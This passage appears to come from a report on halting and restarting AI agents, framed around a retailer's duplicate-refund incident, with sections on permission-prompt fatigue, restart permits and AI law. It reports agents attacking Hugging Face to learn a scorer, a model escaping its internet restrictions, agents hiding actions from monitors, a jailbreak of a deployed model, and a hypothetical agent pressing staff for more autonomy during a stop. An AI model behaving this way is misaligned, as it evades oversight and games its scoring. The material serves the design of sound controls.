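Half may be too high an estimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment and answered the program's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

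| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Highest error rate consistent with 50 clean approvals |
|---|---|
| All | 5.8% |
| Half | 11.6% |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | 34% |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 43% |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts) | No limit |

In the last row, an agent that got every refund wrong would still have about an 8% chance of 50 approvals in a row.

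The lower rows are not estimates for the refund desk, where a clerk who knows the returns policy may catch far more than a tester reading commands in someone else's project. Anthropic also published the figures to promote an automatic alternative to human review. Still, the rows show how quickly a clean record loses its value when reviewers are inattentive. The retailer could measure its own catch rate by slipping some amounts it knows are wrong into the queue before the payment stage.

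The bound also assumes that somebody chose 50 cases in advance and then looked at the result. The retailer's program instead waits until the agent gets 50 approvals in a row, which favours the agent. Even if people correct 10% of the agent's suggestions, it will eventually reach 50, after about 1,900 refunds on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running programming agents, notes that nine clean approvals out of ten and ninety out of a hundred both give 90%, but the smaller sample is much less precise. The guide cites one practitioner's suggestion that an agent should earn more autonomy at about 95% unmodified approvals. Showing with 95% confidence that the approval rate is above 95% takes 59 approvals in a row, so the retailer's 50 are too few.

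On Tuesday the more basic problem is that the record may measure the wrong thing. Reviewers judged whether each refund was for the right amount but did not see how many times it was paid, so all 50 customers may have received their money twice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that rising approvals alongside rising rollbacks are a reason not to grant more autonomy, and the retailer is about to reverse many payments. The guide adds that a track record describes only the model version, instructions and surrounding software that produced it, so the repair that ends the incident may also make the record obsolete.

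Shajari distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies to present conditions, which a manager could easily confuse. The log of 50 approvals can be accurate and yet no longer apply. For claims about security, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) calls for more than a record produced inside the agent's own session, such as an independent audit.

The proposal may still be correct. If the fault lies in the payment software, the agent's judgement is as good as it was on Monday. Human review is also not always safer, since Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. But Anthropic reached its conclusion after months of testing, which included attacks that its developers had never seen, whereas the refund agent's proposal is based on a count of 50.

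Waiting also costs little. Say that the higher limit would let the agent take over 100 refunds a day, with an average value of £120, and that a clerk on £15 an hour spends two minutes checking each one. A day's delay then costs £50 in staff time. If clerks catch half of the errors and each missed error loses the full £120, ending their checks adds a daily loss of:

100 × £120 × 0.5 × error rate = £6,000 × error rate

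The checks pay for themselves if the error rate is above about 0.8%. Fifty approvals are consistent with any error rate from zero to 11.6%, so they are too few to determine whether the £200 limit would save or lose money. Determining this would take about 720 clean approvals in a row.

The stop itself costs much more, but that doesn't affect this comparison, because accepting the proposal would not release any payments before the restart.

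### Who is entitled to say yes

Until 14:00, the refunds team could decide how much its agent did on its own. The head of operations then took that decision away from every team at once. A proposal for more autonomy that appears on a clerk's screen at 14:05 with an "accept" button wrongly implies that she can still make that decision.

Several published designs make autonomy harder to gain than to lose. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent moves up a level in a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but moves down automatically when its work gets worse. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) sets similar rules for agents that repair computer networks. To move up, they must meet every performance threshold over a minimum period, including one for how often people overrule them. They lose a level automatically if failures in one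 category of incident become too frequent. These designs are proposals and don't show that the asymmetry prevents harm. But letting staff expand the system's autonomy with one click during a stop would reverse the asymmetry, because a clerk could immediately loosen restrictions that the head of operations had just imposed.

The retailer's own rules weaken this argument somewhat. Teams can still change their saved settings during a stop, so the team leader can still make the decision that the panel prompts. But a team leader who opens the settings page unprompted during an incident has decided that the limit deserves attention now and can explain why, whereas the panel appears because a counter reached 50.

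The clerk who has paid refunds by hand all afternoon may know better than the head of operations whether £50 is a sensible limit, and Perez treats whose knowledge counts as part of designing any stop. The authority argument doesn't prevent the clerk from asking the agent about its record or telling her manager that the limit is too low. It applies only to an invitation from the system to someone who can't end the stop. If the panel went to the head of operations, objecting to it would require a different argument.

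### Pressure on people who are short of time

Eight people paying 240 refunds an hour handle 30 each. By 15:40 each has handled 50, and more than 700 customers are waiting. If a panel then offered to handle larger refunds for them, they would find it hard to refuse. Research on permission prompts gives some support to this worry.

Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but they were answering a stream of similar questions. A permanent change to a refund limit is a rarer and more serious request. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so people do look harder at some kinds of request. But 62% of users had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or turned the permission checks off. Those were real decisions about standing permissions, so they are closer to the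 £200 panel than the experiment is. The 62% figure doesn't count how many such offers people turned down.

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The last figure is probably too low, since people may not notice or admit that they have stopped paying attention. Some practitioners skipped review because of time pressure, and a stop adds that pressure too. But 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission, so some staff would press "not now" however long the queue.

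*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group had a model review the actions. The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

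The group with standing rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged every action. About 60% of the overreach in the standing-rules group (148 actions) went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of those actions when the agent asked. Fatigue from prompts doesn't explain this well, because the standing-rules group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while the group that judged every action saw 18.

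Yan's results are mixed evidence for the £200 panel. People approved many things that the agent should not have been doing, simply because it asked. Yet when they wrote their rules beforehand, without a queue, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 and so avoided a permanent commitment. A clerk might be equally cautious about a permanent limit. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, and nobody's money or job was at stake.

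Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, could make the panel more persuasive than Yan's prompts. Those prompts described each action without recommending it, whereas the panel recommends a change and cites a perfect record. None of these experiments isolated that effect. The panel also omits the fact a clerk most needs, that refunds are going out twice. Missing information is a familiar fault in approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

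The best evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who had researched the topics and stood to win up to £1,000.

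The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI model raised the average donation by 21p compared with a chat about something else, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7p.

Much of this does not carry over to the refund desk. The models had instructions to persuade, and the opinion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The models' advantage seems to have come from volume, as they wrote 294 words per message while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human message length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The £200 panel has 19 words. An agent that staff can chat with is closer to the models in the study, particularly if it answers a question about refunds with several paragraphs on its own reliability.

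Two findings are more worrying for the retailer. Participants were poor at detecting false claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. The effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, but a saved refund limit would stay at £200 until somebody changed it.

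Staff doing the work by hand need relief, and putting more people on the desk would help them straight away. Accepting the system's offer of help would leave their queue just as long at 16:00 and remove a safeguard for the days after the restart, so the offer should be withheld, even though that may seem harsh.

### When a system gains from being trusted

A version of the refund agent could earn one point in training for each refund it pays without human involvement. At 13:59, before the stop, it would earn 12 points a minute, and a higher limit would add a few more. At 14:01, during the stop, it would earn none, so ending the stop would gain it 12 points a minute. A system trained this way therefore has the most to gain from proposing more autonomy when people have just restricted it.

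The £200 proposal would bring the system no benefit until the restart, so the system has a stronger incentive to argue for ending the stop or to exaggerate the backlog. The incentive argument is therefore at least as good a reason to check the system's warnings closely as it is to hide this panel.

It also depends on how developers train their agents, and there is no public evidence that any of them reward a refund agent for gaining autonomy. The closest real case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were taking a scored test. Perez quotes the outside investigators' conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Agents can evidently go to great lengths to learn how they are scored, but this doesn't show that they would also press a clerk for a higher limit. Even without a reward for autonomy, The Off-Switch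 Game gives cause for concern, because a system has less reason to wait for people as it becomes more confident in its own judgement.

The vendor may also have an incentive to get these proposals accepted. A product team that counts accepted proposals as a success will tend to keep whichever wording gets the most clicks, even if the model has no goal of its own. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans in August 2026, it said that users who had already chosen another default might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Anthropic gave safety evidence for the change, and also reported that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code submissions. This isn't improper, but it means the vendor benefits when users accept its offer. A retailer has reason to keep such offers away from its staff during an incident, whether the model or the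 vendor wrote them.

However, investigators may need to see how the system behaves under restriction. If an agent requests more freedom more often after a stop, that is a warning sign, and suppression could hide it. The retailer's log only partly solves this problem because the model never wrote the proposal, so nobody can tell whether it would have been a neutral sentence or a paragraph blaming staff for the delay.

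After an incident, investigators can recover some of what they have lost by giving a copy of the model the same data and request and reading what it writes. The result may differ from what staff would have seen, particularly if the model detects that it is being tested, and a vendor may not allow the exercise. When the software removes a sentence from an otherwise useful message, the log should keep that sentence so that investigators can see the system's attempts to gain autonomy without the clerks seeing them.

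### Weaker rules that might be enough

An organisation that finds full suppression too strict has several other options.

| Rule during the stop | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Label the proposal | Staff know that it has no effect yet and that its evidence is in doubt | They still have to read it and decide |
| Delay it until the stop ends | Staff can work without the distraction | Old proposals arrive together at the restart |
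| Send it to the incident lead | The decision goes to someone with authority | The lead loses time, and the evidence is no better |
| Answer only when asked | A person chooses the moment and the question | A long or one-sided answer can still sway them |

Labelling a proposal would take little effort and hide nothing. The label could read "No effect during the stop. Duplicate refunds under investigation", which would address the consistency argument and part of the evidence argument. But it is doubtful that this would reduce the pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Those labels identified the author, and a label that casts doubt on the evidence might work better, but nobody seems to have tried one in a setting like this.

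Delaying the proposals protects staff during the stop, but staff then see them at the restart, when they are deciding which agents to trust. If 15 of the 40 agents had a proposal waiting, 15 panels would appear that morning, each with a record from before the incident. The software could discard the old proposals and let each agent qualify again on new evidence, but that would amount to suppressing them.

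Sending proposals to the incident lead completely answers the authority argument. It is the best of these options when a proposal bears on the incident, such as a request for access to a tool that could find the duplicates. But reviewing one proposal from each of 40 agents, at two minutes each, would take 80 minutes of an afternoon when the lead has to find a fault, reassure customers and decide when to restart. An agent can usually get the same help by reporting what information it lacks.

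If the agent answers only when asked, the organisation keeps most of what suppression would otherwise lose, and investigators can question the agent directly. Its answers should be short and cite records that staff can check elsewhere, because Hackenburg's participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones. The retailer's rule already allows such answers, so this option is compatible with suppression.

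The retailer should therefore suppress unrequested proposals, let the system answer questions, and keep the log for investigators. The reasons are mostly practical: the proposal can do no good before the restart, its evidence is too thin to settle the matter, and a day's delay costs about £50. The evidence on pressure and incentives gives some further support, but would not be enough to justify the rule by itself. A business with two agents and one manager, who also runs the refund desk, has less need of the rule because the person reading the panel is the one who ordered the stop. A label and a disabled button would probably be enough there.

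## Ending the stop and restoring autonomy

Suppose by 16:00 on Tuesday the retailer's engineers have found the cause of the duplicates. Since an update at 13:00, the agent that registers returns has passed each return to the refund agent twice. The engineers remove the update within the hour, and the refund desk wants its agent back because it can cope without it only until 19:00. If somebody simply turns the switch off, all 40 agents will go back to their saved levels at once, including 38 that nobody has examined.

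### A reset that starts nothing

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop on a factory machine stays in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset must only permit a restart, and starting the machine takes a separate, deliberate command. Without this rule, a worker who released the button on a control desk could start a press while a colleague was still reaching into it.

In software, the rule means that turning off the stop flag must not let any agent act. The formula that lowered the agents' levels doesn't ensure this, because nothing holds an agent below its saved level once the organisation ceiling goes back to 3. It needs a fourth number:

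effective level = min(agent setting, team setting, organisation ceiling, restart permit)

A restart permit is a signed record that names an agent, the highest level it may work at, and the stop that the permit follows. An agent with no permit for the latest stop is limited to level 1. A new stop therefore cancels all earlier permits without anyone having to delete them, and an agent that a developer created during the incident also starts at level 1.

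| Time | What happens | Organisation ceiling | Refund agent's permit | Refunds under £50 | Refunds of £50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:59 | The stop is on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18:00 | Reset | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18:05 | Restart with approval | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18:30 | Full restart | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The gateway also has to refuse old requests. If the refund agent has been retrying the same payment since 14:00, a retry at 18:30 would succeed, even though a clerk may have paid that customer by hand in the meantime. Any request first made before the permit should expire, so the agent has to check the order again.

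OpenAI now uses a form of permit for its research models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company's Control Room gives every research job its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission before producing an answer. A job in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe enough to do.

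### Who signs each step

| Step | What has to be true | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Engineers can produce a duplicate on purpose, using a test order, and explain it | The engineer leading the investigation |
| Fix | The update is gone, and the payment system refuses a second refund for the same item | The owner of the faulty agent, after another engineer has reviewed the change |
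| Verify | On a test copy, each return leads to one payment, and the kill switch still works | Someone from the fraud or finance team |
| Reset | The three signatures above are in place, and nobody is still repairing records | The head of operations |
| Restart | The agent has a permit, which rises in stages | The agent's owner asks, and the head of operations signs |

One person can order the stop, but several must sign to end it, because a needless stop costs the retailer about £1,800, while a restart with the fault still present costs £14,400 an hour in duplicates. The signatories also have different biases. An engineer tends to expect her own repair to work, and the refunds manager wants the queue to disappear.

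Under the US lockout rules, each maintenance worker puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch, and the power stays off until every worker has removed their own. The retailer's control panel could let staff place holds in the same way, so that the stop lasts until everyone has finished. Without these holds, the refund agent would read half-corrected orders if a clerk were still correcting records at 18:00.

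Testing has to continue after the reset. Tuesday's fault duplicated every return, so a few test orders would reveal it, but a partial repair might leave it in one return in 100. It would then take 299 refunds to bring the chance of seeing no duplicate below 5% (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). At 12 refunds a minute, that takes about 25 minutes, so the refund agent works at level 2 from 18:05 to 18:30. Eight people approving refunds at that rate have 40 seconds for each, which is too short to examine them closely, so comparing the payments with the payment company's records is the more useful check.

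### Evidence from the system that was stopped

The refund agent could search its own log and report that it has paid every return exactly once. It could have made the same report in good faith at 13:30 on Tuesday, because it had received each return twice, treated the copies as separate returns, and paid both. The halted system should therefore not supply the deciding evidence for its own restart, even if nobody suspects it of deception.

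It can still help search for faults. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after one of them found a way onto the internet, and then set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. Their findings included previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines (the sealed-off simulated computers that hold the agents), and hidden channels through which agents could communicate, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says some of these weaknesses let the agents reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired them before it resumed training.

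What a halted system reports about holes in its barriers can be a good reason to delay a restart, but it is a poor reason to approve one. An engineer can confirm a hole regardless of who found it, but confirming that no holes remain is much harder. OpenAI took some reassurance from the fact that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But a failed search is reassuring only if the searcher tried hard, and these searchers were models of the kind that the barriers had to contain.

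Outside checks would fill this gap, but they were incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

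### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lifted its grounding of the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its airline had to install new software, move some wiring, test the sensors and complete a flight without passengers. Investigators had traced the two crashes that led to the grounding largely to software that repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. The new software compares two sensors. Pilots also needed new training, including simulator sessions. For aircraft that Boeing had built during the grounding, FAA inspectors issued each airworthiness certificate, a task the agency had often delegated to Boeing.

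American Airlines flew the first US passengers on 29 December, almost six weeks after the order. The order ended only the FAA's own stop. European regulators kept theirs in place until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

Boeing designed the repair, but the FAA decided whether it was good enough. FAA pilots tested it in flight, and the agency's head, Steve Dickson, a former airline captain, flew the aircraft himself before signing the order. In December 2019, when Boeing was hoping for a quick return, he had told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. The retailer's head of operations may likewise have to tell the refunds manager at 18:00 that their schedule is unrealistic.

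In April 2021, after the aircraft had returned to service, airlines grounded dozens of them again because of an unrelated electrical fault. A restart plan should let people stop part of the system again without reopening the whole decision to restart.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's two withdrawn models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were available again in under three weeks. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government acted on 12 June after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

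Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards. Access then returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
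- On 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow.

Perez calls this a structured reopening, done in stages that depend on evidence, and notes that current rules on stopping AI barely cover reopening. But it is a weaker precedent than the 737 MAX, because the directive is unpublished and outsiders can't tell what test the repair had to pass. By Anthropic's account, every model it tested, including much less capable ones, could produce the same exploit, and CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier closed one reported gap but did little to change the danger, and it is hard to say why access was unsafe on 12 June and safe on 30 June.

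The repair also made the product somewhat worse, since the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The retailer's new payment rule has a similar drawback. It will block a legitimate return of two identical shirts unless the system gives each shirt its own number, so somebody has to handle those cases. The people who sign the restart should know about these drawbacks before they sign.

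### The training pauses of 2026

AI developers have also stopped and restarted their own work. OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then decided, one workload at a time, what could safely resume, and gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release.

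OpenAI set a stricter condition for its largest planned training run. That run would wait while the company used smaller ones to test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Under the August plan, OpenAI also expected staff to pause an activity if monitoring software raised a top-priority alert and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was false. On 20 September a model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".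 Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring before it resumed in August, but that was little help when the stop failed. The retailer's verification step therefore includes a test of the switch.

During its September pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models now have less freedom than before the pause, because they train on a stored copy of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access",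 but gives no indication of what those would be. Control Room, which OpenAI introduced later, can stop a job within 35 seconds of an order. In late November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) found no general halt at either OpenAI or Anthropic, although employees of both described unreleased models as harder to control.

Anthropic ended its summer pause sooner for less risky work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. By the start of September, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still off.

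Anthropic's next delay had a review date from the start. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no incident had caused the delay. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and safety than it had reached, and would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress on security by January. It is sensible to fix a date for the review and leave the restart open. But Anthropic judges its own progress, just as OpenAI decides which safeguards justify internet access. The retailer can set a better condition, "no duplicates in 299 refunds", because anyone with the payment records can check it.

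### Three nights of price changes

The engineers examine the remaining 38 agents, starting with those whose stoppage is doing the most harm. The pricing agent comes last, on Friday, because the shop can run on old prices for days. It has kept listing 2,000 proposed prices every night, first at a ceiling of 1 and then without a permit. If the software treats those lists as queued work, granting the agent a permit on Friday morning will release 6,000 changes at once.

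Most of the saved price lists are out of date. Tuesday's list may match a competitor's sale that ended on Wednesday. If the lists run in parallel, Tuesday's price for a product may be applied after Thursday's and replace it. Percentage changes are worse because they compound. If three lists each apply the same intended 10% cut to a £50 lamp, its price falls to £36.45 instead of £45. Even if nobody saved the lists, the scheduler may recreate the problem, since some schedulers can run a job once for each run they missed.

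The retailer should discard all three lists and have the agent calculate a new one from Friday's data. After three days of market movement, some of the changes will be larger than usual, so a person should review any price change of more than, say, 20%. The rest can go out in batches of 100, then 500, then the remainder, with a check of the live shop between batches.

The retailer can't discard refund requests, because it still owes customers the money. Between 14:00 and 18:00, staff paid 960 refunds by hand and another 1,920 requests built up. If the 960 are still in the agent's queue, the agent will try to pay them again, which would cost £38,400 at £40 each. The new rule against second refunds should block these payments, but the retailer should also rebuild the queue from the payment company's records before it signs the permit. The agent can then handle new requests at its normal rate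 while the eight staff work through the backlog, which will take them about eight hours.

### Three ways to give autonomy back

The quickest method is to issue every agent a permit for level 3, so that its saved settings apply again. This takes one decision, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the whole fault comes back at once.

Raising permits one level at a time limits that damage but requires human approval. This works for refunds, but nobody could check each of 2,000 prices every night, so in practice someone would check a sample and approve the batch.

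The retailer could also make agents earn their autonomy again from level 1, as though they were new. This would produce fresh evidence but take a lot of staff time. If each of the 40 agents needed 59 clean approvals in a row, the number that supports an approval rate above 95%, staff would have to review at least 2,360 actions. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 79 hours.

The choice should depend on what caused the stop.

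| Cause | How autonomy returns |
|---|---|
| False alarm | All agents go back to their saved settings |
| Fault in ordinary software, such as the payment system | Agents that use it return one level at a time, and the others go back to their saved settings |
| Fault in one agent | That agent starts again from level 1, agents that receive its work return one level at a time, and the others go back to their saved settings |
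| Fault in a model that several agents share | Every agent that uses the model starts again from level 1 |
| Attack or stolen credentials | Every agent the attacker could have reached gets new keys and starts again from level 1 |
| Cause unknown | Agents that could be involved stay at level 1 or 2, and the others return one level at a time |

After an attack, the saved settings are suspect because the intruder may have changed them. On Tuesday the returns agent starts again from level 1. The refund agent regains autonomy one level at a time, and the other 38 agents return to their saved settings once the engineers confirm that none received the update.

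After a false alarm, the agents should be back at work within minutes. Making every agent start again after every stop would make people slower to use the switch. When a false stop costs £1,800, the head of operations should use the switch if they think there is a 20% chance that something is wrong. If a slow restart raised that cost to £7,200, the threshold would be 50%, and duplicates would keep going out while staff looked for more evidence.

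### The 50 approvals and the £200 limit

The software froze the refund agent's count at 50 when the stop began. After a false alarm, the count can resume. If the agent itself was at fault, or has a new model, the count goes back to zero because the old record describes a different system. Tuesday's stop falls between these cases, so somebody should compare the 50 refunds with the payment company's records and keep only the approvals of refunds that went out once as evidence that the agent chooses sensible amounts.

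Corrections that staff made during the stop also count, so if a clerk changed even one suggested refund above £50 that afternoon, the run of 50 is broken.

If the whole record survives, the count will be 50 at 18:30 and the stop will be off, so the program that drafts proposals will produce the £200 panel again minutes after the restart. To prevent this, the retailer needs a waiting period, such as 30 days at the agent's saved level and a completed review of the incident. Any proposal after that must mention the duplicates and be based on about 720 clean approvals from after the restart, not 50.

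At 14:20 the team leader herself raised the saved limit to £200, and a permit for level 3 would put that change into effect at 18:30. The permit should therefore cover only the settings in force at 13:59. If the team leader still wants £200 on Wednesday, she can ask for it, and the head of operations can decide with the incident report available.

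## What the law requires, and how often AI systems are stopped in practice

The law requires almost none of the retailer's arrangements for stopping and restarting its agents. Trading firms in the EU must be able to withdraw all their orders at once, but the laws written for AI mostly cover particular systems or services, and none requires a company to have a single control over all its agents.

### The European stop button

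The best-known rule is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act of 2024. It covers high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment or credit scoring and those that perform safety functions in products such as lifts. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez notes that the provider must also assess these oversight measures in its technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for customers. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, adds that a system should have built-in limits that it can't override itself. The retailer applies the same principle by keeping its agents away from the stop flag.

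Article 14 gives the company that uses the system, called the deployer, a means of stopping it. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

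Even after those dates, the refund and pricing agents probably won't count as high-risk, though an agent that ranks job applicants would if the retailer recruits in the EU. Tuesday's duplicate refunds would not trigger Article 26(5) in any case, because they cost the retailer money without endangering anyone. A company that built only the stop the Act requires could therefore have one for its recruitment agent but not for its payments.

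Public authorities have no power over the button itself, but they can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system. Under the Act, a recall can mean disabling a system that customers already have. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that the retailer's agents call, to restrict or withdraw it. The retailer would then suddenly lose its model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

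### Seven binding rules among forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found that seven contain a binding stop requirement. He counted a requirement as binding if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires the system to be able to halt.

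| Instrument | What it requires or allows | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers can interrupt a high-risk system, and deployers must suspend a dangerous one | The system in operation |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The system in operation |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorities can require suspension | The system in operation |
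| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order an operator to end a breach of its safety duties | A service |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | A service or its output |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop the service if they find a major security threat | A service |
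| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-made content | One customer's use |

Only the first three provide a way to stop a running system. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national ones because it sets out both what companies must do and what authorities may do in the same event. He doubts that Korea's emergency shutdown would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body exists to use it.

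The proportion depends on whether similar laws are counted separately. Perez's forty include thirteen similar statutes on companion chatbots, which twelve US states passed within eighteen months. Counting these as one makes the proportion seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, and Perez says it probably isn't exhaustive. Governments can often stop an AI system under older powers, as the US government did in June with an export-control directive. The survey therefore supports the claim that AI laws rarely deal with stopping AI systems, but it doesn't show that the law can rarely stop them.

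The seven rules also omit the servers an agent runs on, the processors and the power supply, and none provides for halting a system at several places at once. The retailer needs the gateway, the credential service and the payment system to act together, so complying fully with any of these rules would not give it a working stop.

Lawmakers had reasonable grounds for leaving out such detail. A law that required agents to be stopped at the tool gateway would suit a refund agent but not a robot, and lawmakers writing in 2024 could hardly have foreseen how companies would connect agents in 2026. But without that detail, a company can't tell whether it complies. If an agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, a lawyer could argue either way about whether it halted in a "safe state".

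Voluntary standards cover some of this. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a provision, MANAGE 2.4, that mechanisms to disengage or deactivate an AI system are "in place and applied". ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations, includes guidance on rollback plans and support for turning features off. Under Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard, developers are asked to state how long a rollback or feature shutdown takes to reach every endpoint, which is close to the delay the retailer measures in its drill. These standards bind a company only if it accepts them, for instance in a contract with a customer who insists on them.

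In their published frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each commit to delaying or withholding a model under certain conditions, but Perez finds nothing in those frameworks about stopping a model that is already running. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have a similar gap. They require developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get round their controls, but give nobody the power to interrupt the model.

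The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. The closest thing to an official rule for a British retailer is the NCSC's interim advice to have an emergency shutdown capability, which the retailer is not legally required to follow.

### Proposals in the US Congress

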